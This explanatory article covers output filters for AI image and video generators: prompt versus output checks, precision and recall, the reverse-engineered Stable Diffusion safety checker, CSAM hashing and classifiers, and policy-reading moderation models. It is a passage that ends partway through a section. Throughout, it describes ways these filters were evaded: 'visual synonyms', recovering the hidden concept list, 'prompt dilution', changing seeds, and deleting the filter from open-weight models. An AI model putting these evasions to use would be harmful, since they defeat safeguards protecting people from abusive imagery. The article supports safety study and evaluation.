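# Output filtering for AI-generated images and video: classifiers, replacement outputs and re-generation

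## What an output filter is and where it sits

An output filter is an automatic check that an image or video service runs on each AI-generated result before the user sees it. The filter uses a classifier, a model that scores or labels content for each category of harm, such as sexual content, violence or hate. The categories come from the service's written policy on prohibited content. Output filters work alongside other safeguards, some of which act before the generating model runs and some long after. These safeguards fail in different ways, though people often call all of them "the filter".

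### From prompt to picture

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a picture of a picnic in a park. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a public document on the safety testing of the company's image generator, describes what happens next. A language model first checks the request against policy, and the service refuses the request if it fails. If it passes, a second model in the image system, which OpenAI calls a "safety reasoning model", checks the text again along with any image the user has uploaded. These checks on the request make up the prompt filter. The image model then generates the picture, and the safety reasoning model examines it. The user receives the picture only if it passes.

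Gating means turning the classifier's score into a decision about release. The service can release the picture, or block it and show nothing. It can also send a replacement output, which is a fixed or neutral result such as a black image or a standard message. Or it can generate again, from the same prompt or a changed one, as OpenAI's DALL·E 3 did in 2023 when its classifier detected a suggestive image.

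Video services follow the same order. *Moderation in Real Time* (McDowell, 2026) describes how the video company Runway scans the prompt and any uploaded image or clip, generates the output, scans it, and then blocks it or shows it. This process requires a finished file that the service can check before anyone watches it, and a live stream has no such file.

### Why a harmless prompt can give a prohibited image

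Many image generators are diffusion models, which start from a grid of random numbers called noise. A neural network uses the prompt to estimate which part of the grid is noise. The software removes some of that noise and repeats the step, often dozens of times, until a picture remains. The software generates the starting noise from a number called the seed, so the same prompt with a different seed gives a different picture. Some other generators, such as the image model that OpenAI built into GPT-4o in 2025, are autoregressive, meaning they build an image piece by piece. Their output also depends on random choices.

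A prompt allows many possible pictures, and the model samples one of them for the user. The words "a picnic in the park" leave open who is there, what they are wearing and how they sit. The model fills those gaps with patterns from its training data, and some of those patterns are bad. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) gives a prompt about a leisurely picnic with snacks on a checkered blanket as one example that could lead an early version of the model to produce suggestive images. OpenAI saw the problem most clearly in pictures of women.

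It is hard to say how often harmless prompts produce unsafe images. *ART* (2024) describes an automated search for such prompts, with success rates of 56% to 63% on three open models. A language model repeatedly rewrote those prompts towards a harmful theme, so the figures don't show how often ordinary users would get unsafe images. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, gave 1,000 safe prompts to each of seven versions of one image model, and their classifier marked between 0.5% and 1.5% of the results as unsafe. They attribute this to noise in the classifier, and the true rate may well be lower. A service with millions of users should still expect some unsafe images from safe prompts, even though they are rare for any one user.

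The seed matters even more when the prompt leans towards prohibited content. In *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) tested models altered with other researchers' methods to "unlearn" a concept such as nudity. They took prompts that gave a clean image under the benchmark's fixed seed and changed only the starting noise. The erased content came back in up to 55% of generations. A clean test image is therefore weak evidence that the next image from the same prompt will also be clean.

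### How it differs from other safeguards

A prompt filter checks the text of a request. It can stop a bad request before the service uses any compute on generation, but it depends on the user's wording. OpenAI's testers got around DALL·E 3's prompt filter with what OpenAI calls visual synonyms, such as "red liquid" in place of "blood".

Training-data filtering happens earlier still. The developer removes unsafe images from the dataset so that the model has less unsafe material to learn from. Friedrich and colleagues trained the same model on datasets with different shares of unsafe images, then gave each version 10,000 prompts, nine-tenths of them adversarial (chosen to draw out unsafe images). When 9.6% of the training images were unsafe, 26.4% of the outputs were unsafe. When none were, 16.6% of the outputs were still unsafe. They think the most likely explanation is that the model can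 combine individually harmless elements into an unsafe picture. Data filtering makes unsafe outputs less likely, but it does not check the images the model produces.

A developer can also train the chatbot to refuse to call the image tool. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports the effect of adding these refusals to the prompt and output checks. On prompts from human testers who were trying to break the system, the share of safe results rose from 95.5% to 97.1%, while the share of permitted requests that went through fell from 94.1% to 85.6%. On prompts that resembled real use, both changes were under half a percentage point. Training can also change what the image system draws. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports that a "thinking" mode trained to turn bad requests into safe pictures produced prohibited images 6.7% of the time on adversarial prompts,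 against 22.0% for the ordinary mode.

Moderation after publication deals with images already in circulation, such as when a social network deletes a post or a developer asks a website to take an image down. By then other people may have seen and copied the image. The output filter runs just before that stage, at the last point when only the service has the image.

### Three cases

The first case is a harmless prompt that produces a bad image, as in the picnic example. The prompt filter has nothing to catch, and the earlier safeguards only make such an image less likely, so only the output filter can still stop it.

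Checking the image has the same advantage when requests are disguised. In the Images 2.0 tests, OpenAI collected 685 images that broke its policy. The image check caught 598 of them and the prompt check 529; together they caught 658. Of those, 129 were caught only by the image check and 60 only by the prompt check. All the prompts were deliberate attempts to provoke violations, so the 129 reflect evasive wording rather than innocent accidents.

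An output filter does not always do better than a prompt filter. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, tested several filters one at a time on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an image model from 2022, and generated two images for each risky prompt. With no filter, 79.0% of prompts gave at least one risky image. A keyword list cut that to 11.9% and a text classifier to 17.0%, while two image classifiers cut it only to 66.2% and 51.0%. The comparison favours the prompt filters, since the researchers had polished the prompts to make their risky meaning clear and had built the keyword list around the benchmark's own categories. One of the image classifiers was good at detecting pornography and little else. Attacks that swapped the risky words for invented ones also got past the keyword list in many categories. Even with these caveats, the results suggest that checking the image helps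 only if the classifier can recognise what is in it.

In the reverse case, a bad prompt leads to a harmless result, so a prompt filter blocks the request but an output filter releases the image. When OpenAI built the output classifier for DALL·E 3, its engineers labelled training images as safe or unsafe according to the prompt. They found that prompts flagged "unsafe" could still give safe images, and the resulting wrong labels damaged the classifier. In the newer Images 2.5, 77.0% of the prompts that OpenAI designed to break policy produced a safe picture. The share was 90.4% for political content and 10.4% for sexual content. Whether blocking such a request is a mistake depends on whether the policy prohibits the request itself or only the unsafe image.

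Edits to uploaded photos are harder to filter. Suppose someone uploads a picture of a colleague and asks for the same person in swimwear. The photo is innocent, the wording is mild, and the result may look like an ordinary holiday snapshot. The edit is objectionable because the person is real and did not agree to it. A classifier that receives only the finished image cannot tell whether the person is real, so edits also need checks on the request. For Images 2.5, OpenAI therefore analyses the upload and the prompt together to look for malicious edits. When it launched image generation in GPT-4o, it also ran a classifier on every uploaded image to detect realistic children, and did not allow edits of those photos.

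### Threshold, recall, false-block rate and precision

A classifier usually returns a score, such as a number between 0 and 1, and the service sets a threshold above which it treats an output as prohibited. For example, a service might generate 100 images, 10 of which break its policy, and block every image that scores above 0.5.

| | Blocked | Released | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 8 | 2 | 10 |
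| Permitted | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

Recall is the share of prohibited outputs that the filter blocks, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The false-block rate is the share of permitted outputs that it blocks, here 9 of 90, or 10%. Precision is the share of blocked outputs that were prohibited, here 8 of 17, or 47%. Lowering the threshold can only add to the blocked outputs, so recall and the false-block rate each rise or stay the same.

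Precision also depends on how common prohibited images are. If only 1 image in 100 broke the policy, a filter with the same recall and false-block rate would have a precision of about 7%, meaning that about 93% of the images it blocked would be blocked by mistake.

Interpreting published figures requires these definitions. For the ordinary mode of Images 2.0, OpenAI reports that the prompt and image checks combined had a recall of 96.1%, and that 99.1% of adversarial prompts led to a safe output. Both figures are based on the same 27 missed images, but recall is calculated over the 685 prohibited images and the safe-output figure over all 3,112 images in the test, most of which were harmless to begin with. OpenAI deliberately traded precision for recall in the classifier it used on uploads to GPT-4o, tuning it to label doubtful cases "child". Its recall for realistic children was 97%, but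 its precision was 80%, meaning that one in five of its "child" labels was wrong.

The percentages also depend on judgements about which images were really prohibited, and these are less reliable than a reader might assume from the percentages. In the Images 2.0 test, an automated grader decided by consensus over ten judgements. Friedrich and colleagues ran four safety classifiers over the same pictures from one model and got unsafe rates from 9.2% to 19.3%.

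### What an output filter cannot do

An output filter runs after the content has been generated. When it blocks a picture of a brawl, little is lost except some computing time. But with child sexual abuse material (CSAM), the service has still produced the material it most wants to prevent, even if nobody sees it. That is a strong reason to act earlier as well. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [dev]* model card describes filtering known CSAM out of the training data and then fine-tuning the image model (training it further) to suppress any CSAM it could still generate.

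A more basic limit is that an output filter restrains the users of a service but not whoever runs the model. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers produced by training, so anyone can download and run the model. The output filter is normally separate software that runs after the model, so whoever controls the computer can delete it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists removing such code among the ways to strip safeguards from open-weight models, along with fine-tuning them for harmful uses.

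*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares two image generators released in 2022. OpenAI kept DALL·E 2 on its own servers, with filters on prompts and images. Four months later, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion for download with a classifier that any user could easily disable. DALL·E 2's safeguards were imperfect, but the researchers know of no evidence that anyone used it at scale to make intimate images of particular people. Versions of Stable Diffusion became effective tools for making such images, partly because users could remove the filter and partly because the model's training data contained a good deal of pornography.

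Developers who cannot control how their models are used usually rely on licences instead. The repository for FLUX.2 [dev] includes input and output filters, and the model's licence requires users to run filters or review images by hand. Black Forest Labs may check known deployers at random. Kamachee and colleagues consider usage terms effectively unenforceable for an open-weight model, whereas Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) describes the company's licences as enforceable. The two views mostly concern different users. A licence is easier to enforce against a business that sells an app built on FLUX, which can be identified and has something to lose, than against a person running the model at home, who is very hard to find. Black Forest Labs concedes that others can run its models without appropriate safeguards and that it cannot fully withdraw copies after release.

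Safety in open-weight models therefore depends more on what the developer does during training. Friedrich and colleagues call such measures more durable than filters, which is partly right. But when they fine-tuned their cleanest model on a small set of safe images, its unsafe outputs rose from 16.6% to 25.3%, even without an attacker. Black Forest Labs reports that its safety training cut vulnerabilities by 77% to 98% before release, but its tests did not measure how well that protection survives fine-tuning intended to remove it.

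## Comparing an image with a list of forbidden concepts: the Stable Diffusion filter

Stable Diffusion came with an easily disabled classifier in 2022 that compares each new image with a short list of forbidden phrases and blocks the image if it is too similar to any of them. It is still the best-documented output filter of its kind, because its code is public and *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (Rando, Paleka and colleagues, 2022) explains most of what its developers had left unexplained.

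### Where the filter is now

A developer added the filter's weights to the model's page on the sharing site Hugging Face on 20 August 2022, two days before the public release, according to the file history of CompVis' *stable-diffusion-v1-4* (2022). Researchers who got the model earlier that month had used it without a filter. CompVis, a research group at LMU Munich, has kept the filter in the same repository as the model.

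Newer open models generally come with a different safeguard or none. Stability AI's *Stable Safety* page emphasises removing unsafe images from the training data for the versions of Stable Diffusion that the company developed alone. People who wanted the old filter on Stable Diffusion 2.1 had to attach it themselves, and the forum thread *How to enable safety checker in stable-diffusion-2-1 pipeline?* shows them sharing code to do it. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, published Qwen-Image in 2025 with no safety checker among its files.

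The filters that Black Forest Labs supplies with FLUX.2 [dev] also look for images that infringe intellectual property. The company's rules are looser for some of its smaller models. According to the model card for Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [klein] 4B Base*, anyone using the 9-billion-parameter versions must run filters or review images by hand, while the company only encourages this for the 4-billion versions. Two newer models, FLUX.3 Image Klein and Qwen-Image 2.1, joined Hugging Face's Diffusers software library in October 2026. Releasebot's *diffusers Updates & Release Notes* (2026) mentions no safety checker in its summaries of the two models, though release notes could easily leave this out.

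The 2022 filter is now used mostly in side projects and research. In *nsfw-filter-custom*, the developer littletry offers a modified copy with an adjustable threshold. Poppi (2025) compared newer classifiers with the method, and Piao (2026) classes this kind of matching as "traditional".

### How CLIP compares a picture with words

The filter relies on CLIP, an OpenAI model with one encoder for images and another for text. Each encoder turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers (here 768) that represents the image or text. According to CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker*, training adjusts the two encoders so that a picture and its caption get similar embeddings. After training, the embedding of the word "dog" should be closer to that of a dog photo than to that of a bridge photo, even if neither photo was in the training data.

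To measure closeness, the filter uses cosine similarity. Each embedding can be treated as an arrow, and cosine similarity depends only on the angle between two arrows:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds up the products. Dividing by the product of the arrows' lengths removes the effect of length. The highest possible value is 1. With two-number lists, (3, 4) and (4, 3) give 24 / 25 = 0.96 because they point in nearly the same direction, while (3, 4) and (−4, 3) give 0 because they are at right angles.

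Comparing image embeddings with text embeddings lets a developer build a classifier without collecting any unsafe pictures. The developer writes a phrase, runs it through the text encoder once and stores the resulting embedding. Any picture whose embedding is close enough to the stored one counts as a match.

### The flagging rule

The Stable Diffusion filter stores 17 of these phrase embeddings, one for each forbidden concept. The developers set each one's threshold by hand, between 0.18 and 0.22. The thresholds are this low because in CLIP even a picture and a fitting caption usually score far below the maximum of 1.

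The filter also stores three "special care" embeddings, each with its own threshold. A match with any of them makes all 17 main thresholds stricter by 0.01 but never blocks a picture by itself.

In the code that Hugging Face (2023) published, the rule works as follows. Let x be the embedding of the picture, cᵢ the embedding of main concept i, and tᵢ its threshold. Let a be the adjustment, which is 0.01 if the picture exceeds the threshold of any special-care concept and 0 otherwise. The filter flags the picture if, for at least one of the 17 concepts,

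cos(x, cᵢ) − tᵢ + a > 0

The pseudocode in the appendix to Rando and colleagues' paper reverses the condition for the adjustment, adding 0.01 when there is no special-care match. The code and the paper's main text are consistent with the rule given here.

The thresholds in the following example are real, but the similarity scores are invented. The main concept is "nsfw", short for "not safe for work", and the special-care concept is "young child". Both pictures show an ordinary day at the beach, and all the other concepts score too low to matter.

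| | Beach with adults only | Beach with a child |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to "young child" (threshold 0.220) | 0.150 | 0.231 |
| Adjustment | 0 | 0.010 |
| Similarity to "nsfw" (threshold 0.190) | 0.184 | 0.184 |
| Result of the formula | −0.006 | 0.004 |
| Decision | Released | Blocked |

The two pictures have the same "nsfw" score, but the filter blocks only the one with the child. Being stricter when a child is present makes sense because a missed image would be much worse, but it also means that the filter will block some innocent family pictures. A comment in Hugging Face's code describes the same trade-off for the whole filter.

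The code also rounds each result to three decimal places before comparing it with zero. A second version of the function, written for a different model format, skips the rounding. A picture that exceeds a threshold by less than 0.0005 would therefore pass the first version and fail the second, though this will rarely matter.

When the filter flags a picture, the software returns a black image in its place.

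### What was on the list

The developers published the 17 concepts only as embeddings, without the words behind them. There is no simple way to turn an embedding back into a phrase, but it is easy to guess a phrase, embed it with CLIP's text encoder and check whether the result matches, much as people recover weak passwords.

Rando and colleagues compiled candidate concepts from the 10,000 most common English words, several collections of swear words, names for body parts and the names of large Reddit forums. They ran these through the same version of CLIP, which they had to find in unmerged code because the developers had not documented it. A cosine similarity of 1 meant that a candidate matched a forbidden concept. For phrases of more than one word, they guessed combinations based on the closest single words. The computation took about a minute on one rented graphics card.

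They recovered 15 of the 17 main concepts exactly and came close on the other two. All 17 were sexual, including "nude", "porn", "explicit content" and "18+". The three special-care concepts all described children. They matched two of these exactly and guessed "small girl" for the third, which was "little girl".

Someone later pointed the researchers to a plain-text list of concepts, which let them check their guesses. The list was in a repository belonging to LAION, the organisation behind Stable Diffusion's training dataset, and nothing there linked it to the filter. It showed that one main concept, which they had guessed was "naked person", was "naked child". The list also had five special-care concepts, while the filter uses three, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

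None of the 17 concepts covered violence. The model's own terms listed "egregious violence and gore" as misuse (reproduced in Boykis, 2022, *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter*), but the filter had no way to detect either. When Rando and colleagues generated violent pictures, the filter let them through. It also let through violent pictures of children, because a special-care match only tightens the thresholds for sexual concepts. This is a gap in the list rather than in the method, since a developer could have added a phrase about gore in minutes, though CLIP might not have matched it reliably.

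### Harmless pictures that matched

Rando and colleagues also found that the filter blocked some harmless pictures. They asked Stable Diffusion several times, with different seeds, for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit. The filter blocked 8 of 15 attempts, although the pictures were not explicit. When they replaced Trump with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman", it blocked none.

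Fifteen pictures are too few to give a reliable rate, but a gap between 8 and 0 is unlikely to be due to chance. All the blocked pictures that the researchers show exceeded the threshold for "nsfw", and some were also close to "uncensored" and "18+". The paper does not say where the association came from. CLIP learned from pictures and captions, and a word like "uncensored" appears around political material as well as pornography, which may partly explain the association. The filter treated one politician differently because the developers adopted CLIP's associations along with its embeddings, not because anyone chose to. They could not have seen from the list of 17 phrases which other concepts CLIP places close to them.

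Other false matches are even harder to explain. The filter flagged some abstract images as close to both "nude" and a special-care concept. Boykis got a black image instead of a picture of dolphins, with a message that suggested a different prompt or seed but did not name the matching concept. The code calculates a score for every concept but passes on only a yes or no, so users cannot tell how close a match was. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski (2023) rejected the filter for research on image editing because of its high false-positive rate, but considered it suitable for warning users. Later audits examined its false blocks more closely.

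### Why a small part of a picture counts for little

CLIP produces one embedding for the whole picture. The embedding of a picture showing a single person against a plain wall mostly represents that person. If the same person is a small figure in a crowded scene, the embedding also represents everything else, which makes it less similar to the embedding of any phrase that describes only the person.

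A simplified calculation illustrates how much unrelated content can lower a picture's score. Suppose the explicit part of a picture would score 0.26 on its own against a forbidden concept, above a threshold of 0.19. The rest of the picture is unrelated to the concept and adds an equally long vector at right angles to the first. The combined score is 0.26 divided by the square root of 2, or about 0.18, so the picture passes. Real embeddings do not add up this neatly, but unrelated content still lowers the score.

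Unlike the filter, people consider a whole picture explicit if one detail is, however much harmless scenery surrounds it. Rando and colleagues call this weakness in the filter "prompt dilution", and in one of their tests it let about half of the explicit images through. A lower threshold would catch more of them, but it would also block more harmless pictures like the dolphins.

They suggest dividing the picture into parts and checking each one, or retraining CLIP so that explicit content weighs more heavily in the embedding. Checking the parts addresses the cause more directly, but it requires several checks per picture, and each extra check could block something harmless.

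### Should the list have been secret?

The developers gave two reasons for hiding the words. They told Rando and colleagues that they wanted to limit users' exposure to explicit content. In *Add safety module functionality to readme*, natolambert explained on the model's page that hiding the concepts would make the filter harder to reverse-engineer.

Secrecy failed on that second count, since the words were recovered with about a minute of computing. Even if it had worked, it would not have protected the filter much, because neither prompt dilution nor deleting the filter requires knowing the list. The concern about exposure is more reasonable, and Rando and colleagues accept it as valid. But the list is 17 short phrases, and a content warning in front of it would have dealt with most of the problem.

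Their main argument for publishing concerns the people who build apps on the model. A developer who saw that Stable Diffusion came with a "safety checker" might well have assumed that it covered violence, and so seen no reason to add a filter that did. In the discussion under natolambert's change, a user asked for at least "broad hints" about what the filter detected besides nudity, which turned out to be nothing. The filter's model card listed the developer, training data and test results as "More information needed".

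Rando and colleagues also cite an old principle of computer security, that a system should stay safe even when attackers know how it works. They add that a hidden list could conceal censorship. They make the same criticism of closed services, because OpenAI had described DALL·E's filter only in outline.

The argument is weaker for closed services. An outsider cannot download a hosted filter's embeddings and test thousands of guesses against them, so hiding the exact phrases and thresholds slows evasion. That is a reason to keep those details private, but not the categories the filter blocks. Users can find out by trial and error whether a service blocks gore, and a business that relies on the filter needs to know before it launches.

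## Trained classifiers and models that read a written policy

The developers of the Stable Diffusion filter needed no unsafe pictures to build it, because they wrote short phrases and used CLIP to compare images with them. Most later filters learn from examples that people have labelled, and some of the newest take the service's policy as text. Others compare a picture with stored pictures, in a few cases before the picture is finished. Depending on the design, changing the rules can require anything from editing a sentence to collecting and labelling thousands of new images.

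### Classifiers trained on labelled images

To train a classifier, people label a large set of images. The training software runs each image through a neural network, compares the scores with the labels, and adjusts the network slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, the developers test the network on images that were not used in training. The classifier's decisions about what is prohibited depend on how people applied the labels, even where those labels differ from the written policy.

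Schramowski and colleagues released Q16 in 2022. Like the Stable Diffusion filter, it compares CLIP's embedding of a picture with stored embeddings, but it stores only two, one for acceptable images and one for inappropriate ones. Both are trained on photographs that people had rated from immoral to moral. CLIP stays unchanged, so training takes little compute, and a developer with different ratings could repeat it quickly. The ratings covered many kinds of wrongdoing, so Q16 can flag some of the violence that the Stable Diffusion list omitted. But it doesn't distinguish between kinds of inappropriate content, so a service cannot use it to allow gore and block nudity.

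NudeNet, an open-source detector, covers much less but gives more detail. It draws a box around each thing it recognises and attaches a score and a label, mostly for exposed or covered body parts. To train a detector, people have to draw boxes on the training images by hand, which takes longer than ticking a category. The service using NudeNet sets its own rule, such as blocking any picture with exposed genitals that score above 0.5. Each box has its own score, so harmless scenery lowers the result less than it does with a single CLIP embedding. However, NudeNet has no label for violence, and a list of body parts cannot distinguish a breastfeeding mother from pornography.

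Commercial classifiers cover more categories in one model. Hive's *Visual Moderation* documentation describes a classifier with many "heads", each of which scores the picture on one question, such as whether it shows sexual activity. Each head gives one score for yes and another for no, independently of the other heads, so a picture can score 0.99 for "no sexual activity" and still show nudity or a sex toy.

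These heads have very specific definitions. A textbook drawing of genitals counts as explicit under the main "not safe for work" head but not under a second head for realistic nudity, which ignores medical diagrams and classical paintings. An education site could use the second head to avoid blocking its own biology lessons. Hive labels a collage according to the most explicit image in it, as a person would, whereas CLIP averages the whole scene. Hive also labels unclothed babies and toddlers as clean. That is sensible for family photos, but it means a classifier for adult sexual content can't replace one that detects child abuse.

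If the existing classes cover a new rule, adding it takes a few lines of code. Hive gives the example of a platform that accepts swimwear but not other suggestive pictures. The platform allows images that score above 0.9 for both "suggestive" and "female swimwear", and flags everything else above 0.9 for "suggestive". Both scores describe the whole picture, so this rule would wrongly allow a picture of a woman in a bikini beside someone in lingerie, unless the platform also checked the underwear heads. If no class fits, as with the flag of a newly banned organisation, somebody has to label new images and retrain the model.

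Customers who use another company's classifier usually cannot retrain it. OpenAI offers developers a free moderation model that returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories. Only six of them work on images: sexual content, two for violence and three for self-harm. The others, including hate, harassment and sexual content involving minors, work only on text. If a developer sends an image alone, the model returns 0 in those categories, which the developer could mistake for a sign that the image was checked and found safe. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model, which can change how a customer's filter behaves, and warns that policies based on its scores may need recalibrating.

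The scores describe content, and the customer sets the policy for acting on them. In OpenAI's example, a frame from a war film scores above 0.8 for violence. A film studio and a children's app would get the same score but should handle the frame differently.

### Matching known illegal images

The oldest check for CSAM matches files against known illegal images, without judging what the files show. Software turns each known image into a hash, a short code that serves as a fingerprint, and compares the hashes of new files with the list. Companies receive only the hashes, so they can search for these images without holding them.

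An ordinary file hash changes completely if one pixel changes. Services therefore use perceptual hashes, which stay similar when someone resizes or recompresses a picture. Meta's PDQ, one of the tools that OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* recommends, works roughly as follows:

1. It shrinks the picture to a small grid of grey pixels.
2. It measures the strength of 256 broad patterns of light and dark in that grid.
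3. For each pattern it records a 1 if the strength is above the median and a 0 if it is below.

The result is a string of 256 ones and zeros. To compare two pictures, the software counts the positions where their strings differ. Unrelated pictures differ in about 128 positions on average, and a typical setting treats about 30 or fewer differences as a match. A heavy crop or a rotation can push a copy past that limit.

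Hash matching requires no training, and changing the rules means adding or deleting a hash. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives reports of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) from American companies, supplies lists of hashes, including one for AI-generated CSAM. The Internet Watch Foundation in Britain runs a matching service for small firms.

ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) points out that newly created material cannot match any existing hash, and nearly everything an image generator produces is new. Hash matching is therefore much more useful on uploads than on outputs, since someone may be trying to edit an image that is already on a list. OpenAI matches hashes to find known material and also runs a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, on uploads.

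### Classifying new abuse images

A CSAM classifier estimates whether a previously unseen image shows child sexual abuse. It works like other trained classifiers, but its training data are much harder to obtain. Possessing the images is a crime in most countries, so an ordinary company cannot assemble a training set itself and has to work with an organisation that holds the material lawfully.

Developers also try to avoid keeping the images they check. According to Hive's *CSAM Detection* page, a classifier the company offers with Thorn converts each image or video into embeddings, permanently deletes the original, and classifies only the embeddings.

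Until recently, outsiders knew almost nothing about how well CSAM classifiers worked. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI released one free to approved organisations and published a model card describing the classifier's design, data, tests and limits (OpenAI, 2026). ROOST, a non-profit that makes free safety tools, calls it the first model card for any CSAM classifier. ROOST is not a neutral observer, because it built the classifier into its own review software at launch, but it had been asking developers for such cards for some time.

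OpenAI's classifier takes an image and returns a main signal for CSAM. A separate signal indicates whether the material may be AI-generated, which matters to investigators because a photograph may show a child who needs help now. OpenAI also has internal signals for severe subcategories. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, explain that the partnership with NCMEC let OpenAI train and evaluate the model on access-controlled data from past cases. The model card has a section on removing duplicates, which is important because the same images circulate for years, and a copy in both the training and the test data would make the results look better than they are.

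The offline tests used photographs and AI-generated images that had been kept out of training. The main signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. Rodriguez and colleagues caution that the real gap depends on how closely the test set resembles real cases, and that American racial categories do not measure physical appearance. They add that nobody can say whether rival classifiers do better, because their developers publish no such figures. The classifier also performed worse on images of the youngest children.

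OpenAI's live evaluation used images that users had uploaded. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports the company's estimate that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. It also reports that flagged images were about twice as likely to show abuse, which nearly follows from the first estimate. If 1,000 flags fall to 520 and the number of correct ones stays the same, precision rises by a factor of 1.9. That spares human reviewers a lot of distressing and pointless work. The comparison is little help in judging recall, because neither count includes the images that both tools miss. Results on uploads also may not carry over to images that a model has just generated.

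Three companies tested the classifier before launch, each with a different measure:

- At fal, which hosts image and video models, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new CSAM. Flags with lower scores would presumably have done worse.
- SafetyKit, a moderation company, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children.
- invideo AI, a video generator, banned a user in one in four flagged cases. This is a poor guide to precision, because a company may have reasons not to ban someone even when the flag is right.

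According to ROOST, the card also explains why precision can differ greatly between a test set and real traffic. Precision falls as prohibited images become rarer, and they are far rarer among ordinary uploads than in a test set. fal's 72% suggests that a strict threshold can avoid the worst of this drop, but a company that hired reviewers based on test-set precision could have far too few.

The card lists video among the things OpenAI had not yet tested. It also calls for shared, independent benchmarks, which are hard for a company to create alone when the test images are illegal to possess.

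Changing the rules is difficult here because it means going back to restricted data. For example, laws on drawings differ between countries, and a classifier trained to flag drawings cannot simply be set to ignore them in one country. To get access to the classifier, an organisation must also have people who can review flagged images and report them to NCMEC, which is a burden for a small developer even though the software is free.

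### Models that read the policy

A service can send a vision-language model its written policy along with the generated image, and the model answers in text. In principle, the service can change the policy and apply the new version within hours, without any new training images.

A research group in Darmstadt released LlavaGuard in 2024. The model takes an image and a policy that describes, for each of nine categories, what an image should not contain and what it may contain. It returns a verdict of safe or unsafe, the category concerned, and a short explanation. The researchers fine-tuned a general vision-language model on images that people had labelled. They also paired the same images with altered policies. If a policy no longer prohibited weapons, for instance, the correct answer for a picture of a rifle changed from unsafe to safe. Without such pairs, a model could learn to call rifles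 unsafe and ignore the policy.

Google's ShieldGemma 2 (2025) has a narrower job. It is a model with 4 billion parameters, and its training covered three policies: sexually explicit content, violence and dangerous content. The service sends an image with one policy and asks whether the image violates it. Before answering, a language model gives every possible next word a raw score, and ShieldGemma 2 uses the scores for "Yes" and "No":

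P(Yes) = e^y / (e^y + e^n)

Here y is the raw score for "Yes" and n is the raw score for "No". If y is 2.0 and n is 0.5, the result is 7.39 / (7.39 + 1.65), or about 0.82. The service can compare this with a threshold, as it would a classifier's score. The same method works on general models not trained for moderation, as long as the software can read their raw scores.

A policy's wording can affect the verdict on a borderline image, such as a first-aid leaflet illustration in which gloved hands press a dressing onto a bleeding forearm above three numbered steps. The two rules below are invented, and the verdicts are those a model should reach if it applies each rule correctly.

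| | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Block any image that shows blood or an open wound. | Block images that show injury in order to shock. Allow images that teach medical care. |
| What decides the case | The blood on the forearm | The gloves, the dressing and the numbered steps |
| Verdict | Blocked | Released |

A classifier trained on violence would give this picture the same score under both rules. Rule B gives the better result here, but it is harder to apply because the model has to infer the picture's purpose from its contents. It is also easier to exploit, since a user who wants gore can ask for gloves and numbered steps around it.

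Giving the model the user's prompt as well can help it judge an image's purpose. In *Policy-compliant Generative Artificial Intelligence Deployment Using a Multimodal Critic*, Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe a model that receives the generated image, the prompt and the policy guidelines together. They say that it removes the need for external classifiers, improves both precision and recall, and lets a provider respond quickly to new kinds of violation. The design makes a quick response possible, but it does not guarantee better accuracy, which would need to be measured for each policy. The prompt is also weak evidence of purpose, since a user can write "for a paramedic course" even if there is no such course.

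Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* describes an internal OpenAI tool called Safety Reasoner, which lets the company update its policies in production faster than it could retrain a classifier. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the model to label content under a policy, rewarding consistent judgements and teaching it to explain them. In 2025 the company published a version for outside developers, gpt-oss-safeguard, which reads only text. The "safety reasoning model" that checks pictures in ChatGPT Images appears to do similar work. OpenAI says the safety system for Images 2.5 has the same foundations as the one for Images 2.0, with extra safeguards for new risks.

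A model that reasons about a policy takes more computing power and time than a small classifier. The classifier processes the picture once and returns its scores, while the reasoning model processes the picture and the policy, then writes out its reasoning word by word before it reaches a verdict. The user waits for all of this. ShieldGemma 2 avoids most of the delay by stopping at the first word, but it gives no explanation.

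Adding a sentence to the policy can change verdicts on images the writer never considered, so a careful service will test the edited policy on a set of labelled images before using it. A model can also only apply rules about things it recognises, so a ban on an obscure militia's symbol has no effect if the model has never learned what the symbol looks like.

### Checking an unfinished picture

All of these methods check finished images. A diffusion model builds an image over many steps, so filtering earlier could save time. But a half-finished image is full of noise, which ordinary classifiers handle badly.

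*EDGE-Shield* (Taniguchi, Shimizu and colleagues, 2026) checks for copyrighted characters, artistic styles and the faces of real people. It estimates what the finished picture will look like and compares that estimate with a collection of reference images. The method needs no training, which matters because a model trained last year will not know new films or newly famous people.

The estimate relies on how many recent generators work. During training, the developers mix a clean picture x with random noise ε in proportions that depend on a time t, which runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the finished picture):

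z = t·x + (1 − t)·ε

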